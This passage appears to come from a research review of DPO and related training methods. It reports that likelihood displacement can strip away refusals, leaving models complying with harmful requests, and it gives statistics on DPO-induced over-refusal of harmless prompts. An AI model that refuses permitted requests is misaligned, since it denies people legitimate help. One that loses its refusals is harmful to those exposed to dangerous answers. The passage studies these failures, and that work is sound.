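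DPO on these pairs cut Gemma 2B IT's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama 3 8B Instruct's from 74.4% to 33.4%. These rates are for the training prompts, but the drops on held-out prompts were similar.

The cause lay in the preference pairs, since both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. If Llama refused 74.4% of the time when writing the pairs, at most about 9% of them can have combined a refusal with a harmful answer. Training on the rest mostly taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, and likelihood displacement then moved probability from both refusals to responses outside the pair, many of them harmful.

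The same thing happens with one-word answers. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. They trace this to the vectors that represent words in the model. A DPO step shifts probability towards words whose vectors point in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. As an invented example, suppose one coordinate runs from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives −1 − (−2) = +1, which points towards "Yes".

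For longer responses, they measure similarity with the CHES score:

CHES = ⟨H_c, H_r⟩ − ‖H_c‖²

Here H_c and H_r are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. A higher score means that the model's representations of the two responses are more alike, and it predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. In separate tests on general preference data, the score correctly ranked subsets of pairs by how much displacement they caused, while a count of differing characters or words did not.

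Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores turned the drop in refusals into a rise. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. An SFT term on the chosen response also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. Xu and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since DPO became much safer when they removed pairs whose responses had the same safety label.

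These experiments trained offline on the starting model's own responses, so on-policy data alone doesn't prevent displacement. It contributed to the problem here, because a model that usually refuses will usually write two refusals. Pairs with more varied responses, written by other models and labelled by people, caused no drop. An online method would sample again as the model started to comply, and the judge would mark those harmful answers as worse than refusals. That should correct the mistake, but Razin and colleagues didn't test it.

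### More refusals than anyone wanted

Several later studies of DPO found the opposite problem. Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to reason about safety rules before answering, first with SFT and then with DPO. The DPO stage raised the share of safe answers on unsafe prompts from real users from 86% to 94%. But the model's accuracy on XSTest's safe prompts fell from 91.84% to 80.67%, which means it refused about 19% of these harmless requests, up from 8%.

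That run used artificial rejected responses. An adversarial model planted bad premises in the prompt so that the reasoning after them broke the safety rules. Kumarage and colleagues did this because ordinary sampling gave them chosen and rejected responses that followed the rules almost equally well. When they trained on ordinarily sampled pairs, safety reached 100%, but accuracy on harmless prompts dropped as low as 51.82%.

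Both teams trained on pairs of similar responses from the model itself, but Kumarage and colleagues got too many refusals and Razin and colleagues got too few. The difference may come from how they ranked the responses. Kumarage and colleagues used a safety classifier, which would consistently favor caution. Razin and colleagues ranked most of their pairs with a general reward model, and got similar results when they broke ties at random. Neither team tested this explanation.

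In *Suan*, which provides the broadest evidence on over-refusal, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained eight base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, first with SFT on general instructions and then on a safety dataset of about 27,000 examples. The table averages the results over the eight models. SafeDPO is a version of DPO that also uses separate safety labels, and Suan is the paper's own method. HarmBench contains harmful requests, OR-Bench contains harmless ones that look suspicious, and an AI judge rated helpfulness from 1 to 5.

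| | Harmful compliance (HarmBench) | Over-refusal (XSTest) | Over-refusal (OR-Bench) | Helpfulness (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 39.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.9 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.2 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 4.3 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.4 |

DPO's over-refusal rate on XSTest ranged from 13.6% for Gemma 2 to 37.4% for Mistral. For example, the DPO model refused a request for the steps to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes.

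Cherednichenko and Klypa blame two features of the DPO loss. It keeps pushing on pairs that the model already gets right, because it looks only at movement relative to the reference model. And its β doesn't reliably limit how far the model drifts. Their loss is

L = −log σ( log π(y_c|x) − log π(y_r|x) + τ ) + β Σ log cosh( ½ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )

where the sum covers both responses and τ is 1 in their main experiments. Take a pair whose chosen response starts out with a log-probability 5 higher than the rejected one's. DPO gives it the same starting weight as any other pair, σ(0) = 0.5. The first term of Suan's loss gives it σ(−6), or about 0.002, and hardly touches it. The second term grows when either response's probability moves away from the reference model's, in either direction, which counteracts displacement.

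The comparison favours Suan somewhat. Its inventors chose its settings partly by its scores on XSTest and AlpacaEval, the same benchmarks they then used to compare the methods, while the other methods kept their published defaults. All the methods used a peak learning rate of 0.0002, four times the rate Kumarage and colleagues used for DPO, so DPO might have refused less at a lower rate. IPO had low over-refusal, but it also complied with harmful requests much more often, and its low over-refusal may partly be because training changed the model less. A fairer test would tune each method and compare over-refusal at the same rate of harmful compliance.

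DPO can also reduce over-refusal. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) trained models to refuse in Hausa. After SFT, the models refused fluently but too often. DPO then lowered the false refusal rate to 11%, and the models still refused every harmful prompt.

Even small changes to the loss can matter. Halloran used ten variants of the DPO loss to train Llama 3.2 1B to refuse disguised attacks. The original loss did best. The model trained with it refused 23.9% of the attacks in all ten attempts, on average 2.1 times the rate of the other variants. The test set had only about 115 attacks, so that score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Halloran also found that DPO improved refusal less in four models with a GRPO background, but two of them had only been trained to imitate a GRPO-trained model, so this is weak evidence about online training.

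None of these later studies trained an online method on the same pairs, so they can compare offline losses with each other but can't show whether DPO's effects come from its being offline. A reward model trained on pairs in which the cautious answer always wins could also learn to favour refusal, and PPO would then make the model over-refuse too. Repeating the *Suan* experiment with online DPO and PPO would show whether these methods also cause over-refusal.

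### What makes a persona stable

A model's *persona* is the set of traits and habits of speech it shows across conversations, such as warmth or dry humour. It may be the assistant's default character or a role that the prompt assigns. A stable persona stays the same across topics, through long conversations and after further training on something else. One number isn't enough here either, because a model that ignored a request to speak like a pirate would have a very stable default persona but would be no use for role-play.

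The easiest measure to run is a trait questionnaire, in which the model says whether it agrees with statements about values or personality. Its answers can change easily and may not match how it behaves in conversation. Razin and colleagues ran their "No" and "Never" experiment on statements of this kind. On a questionnaire, the shift to "Yes" would have looked like a change of character, although the training only concerned which form of denial to use.

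Judges, usually other language models, rate whole responses or conversations instead. CharacterBench, for example, has 22,859 samples covering 3,956 characters, and scores them from 1 to 5 on qualities such as memory, behaviour and empathy. But a judge may reward caricature. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) describes a response that earned the top persona score by overusing the character's verbal tics while adding unrelated content. The baseline that produced it averaged 4.9 out of 5 for persona, against 3.1 for the paper's DPO model. On a separate score that penalizes this fault, the baseline got 0.19 and the DPO model 0.63.

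A third approach is to measure the model's internal activations, as Yang and colleagues did when they scored training data for agreement. A *persona vector* is a similar direction in the activations, calculated as the average activation over responses that show a trait minus the average over responses that don't. Measuring activations along this direction can reveal a shift in the trait before it is obvious in the text. However, training may change the network so much that the old direction no longer corresponds to the trait, so researchers need to check it against behaviour in each trained model.

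### Persona training by method

Studies of persona have used both offline and online training, but usually for different purposes. *Open Character Training* (2025), which is mainly offline, uses a constitution, a short description of the desired character, for each of 11 personas. It trains Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B first with DPO on pairs generated for each persona, then with SFT on text in which the model reflects on its own character. The two stages differ in their data as well as their loss, so the recipe can't show what DPO contributes compared with an online method.

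Most of the evidence for online training comes from long conversations. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained models to play people in educational, mental health and open-ended conversations, and checked whether what they said was consistent with the description in the prompt. With PPO, consistency held steady or improved as conversations grew from 10 to 60 utterances, while models trained by imitation tended to become less consistent. But PPO was rewarded for consistency, so its advantage may come from training on the quality that the test measures, rather than from training on fresh samples.

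*OSPD* (2026) comes closest to a matched comparison of DPO and PPO. Its baselines for Qwen2.5 7B include DPO on pairs of in-character and out-of-character responses, and PPO in the style of the previous study, both trained on the same data. But PPO again uses a separate consistency reward, so the two methods don't learn from the same preferences.

Online training can also change a model's persona unintentionally. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) addresses the risk that RLVR makes a model worse at playing assigned roles. On PersonaGym, a role-playing test, its modified RLVR kept models in character better than the other post-training methods it compared. *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025) studies how narrow training can give a model a broadly harmful persona. It used both SFT and reinforcement learning, but did not compare DPO with an online method on the same preference pairs.

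No published persona study seems to hold the preference data fixed across DPO and an online method. An experimenter could fill this gap by running offline DPO, online DPO and GRPO, as proposed above for OLMo's pairs, with several seeds for each method. All runs would start from the same SFT model and the same set of pairs, in which the chosen response might be dry and candid and the rejected one gushing. A second set of runs on ordinary preference data, such as UltraFeedback, would show whether the methods change a model's persona unintentionally.

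The tests should cover topics missing from the training data, conversations of 60 turns in which the user urges the model to drop the character, and requests to play someone else. Human raters should check a sample of the judge's scores. To test whether the persona survives further training, the experimenter could give every model the same SFT on mathematics and measure

share retained = (score after SFT − original score) / (score before SFT − original score)

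where the original score is the starting model's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting model is in character 20% of the time. DPO raises this to 80%, and the mathematics training brings it down to 50%. GRPO raises it to 60%, and it then falls to 44%. The DPO model is still in character more often, but it has kept only half of what it learned, while the GRPO model has kept 60%. A stronger persona may fade at a different rate from a weaker one, so the experimenter should also compare checkpoints that were equally in character before the mathematics training began.
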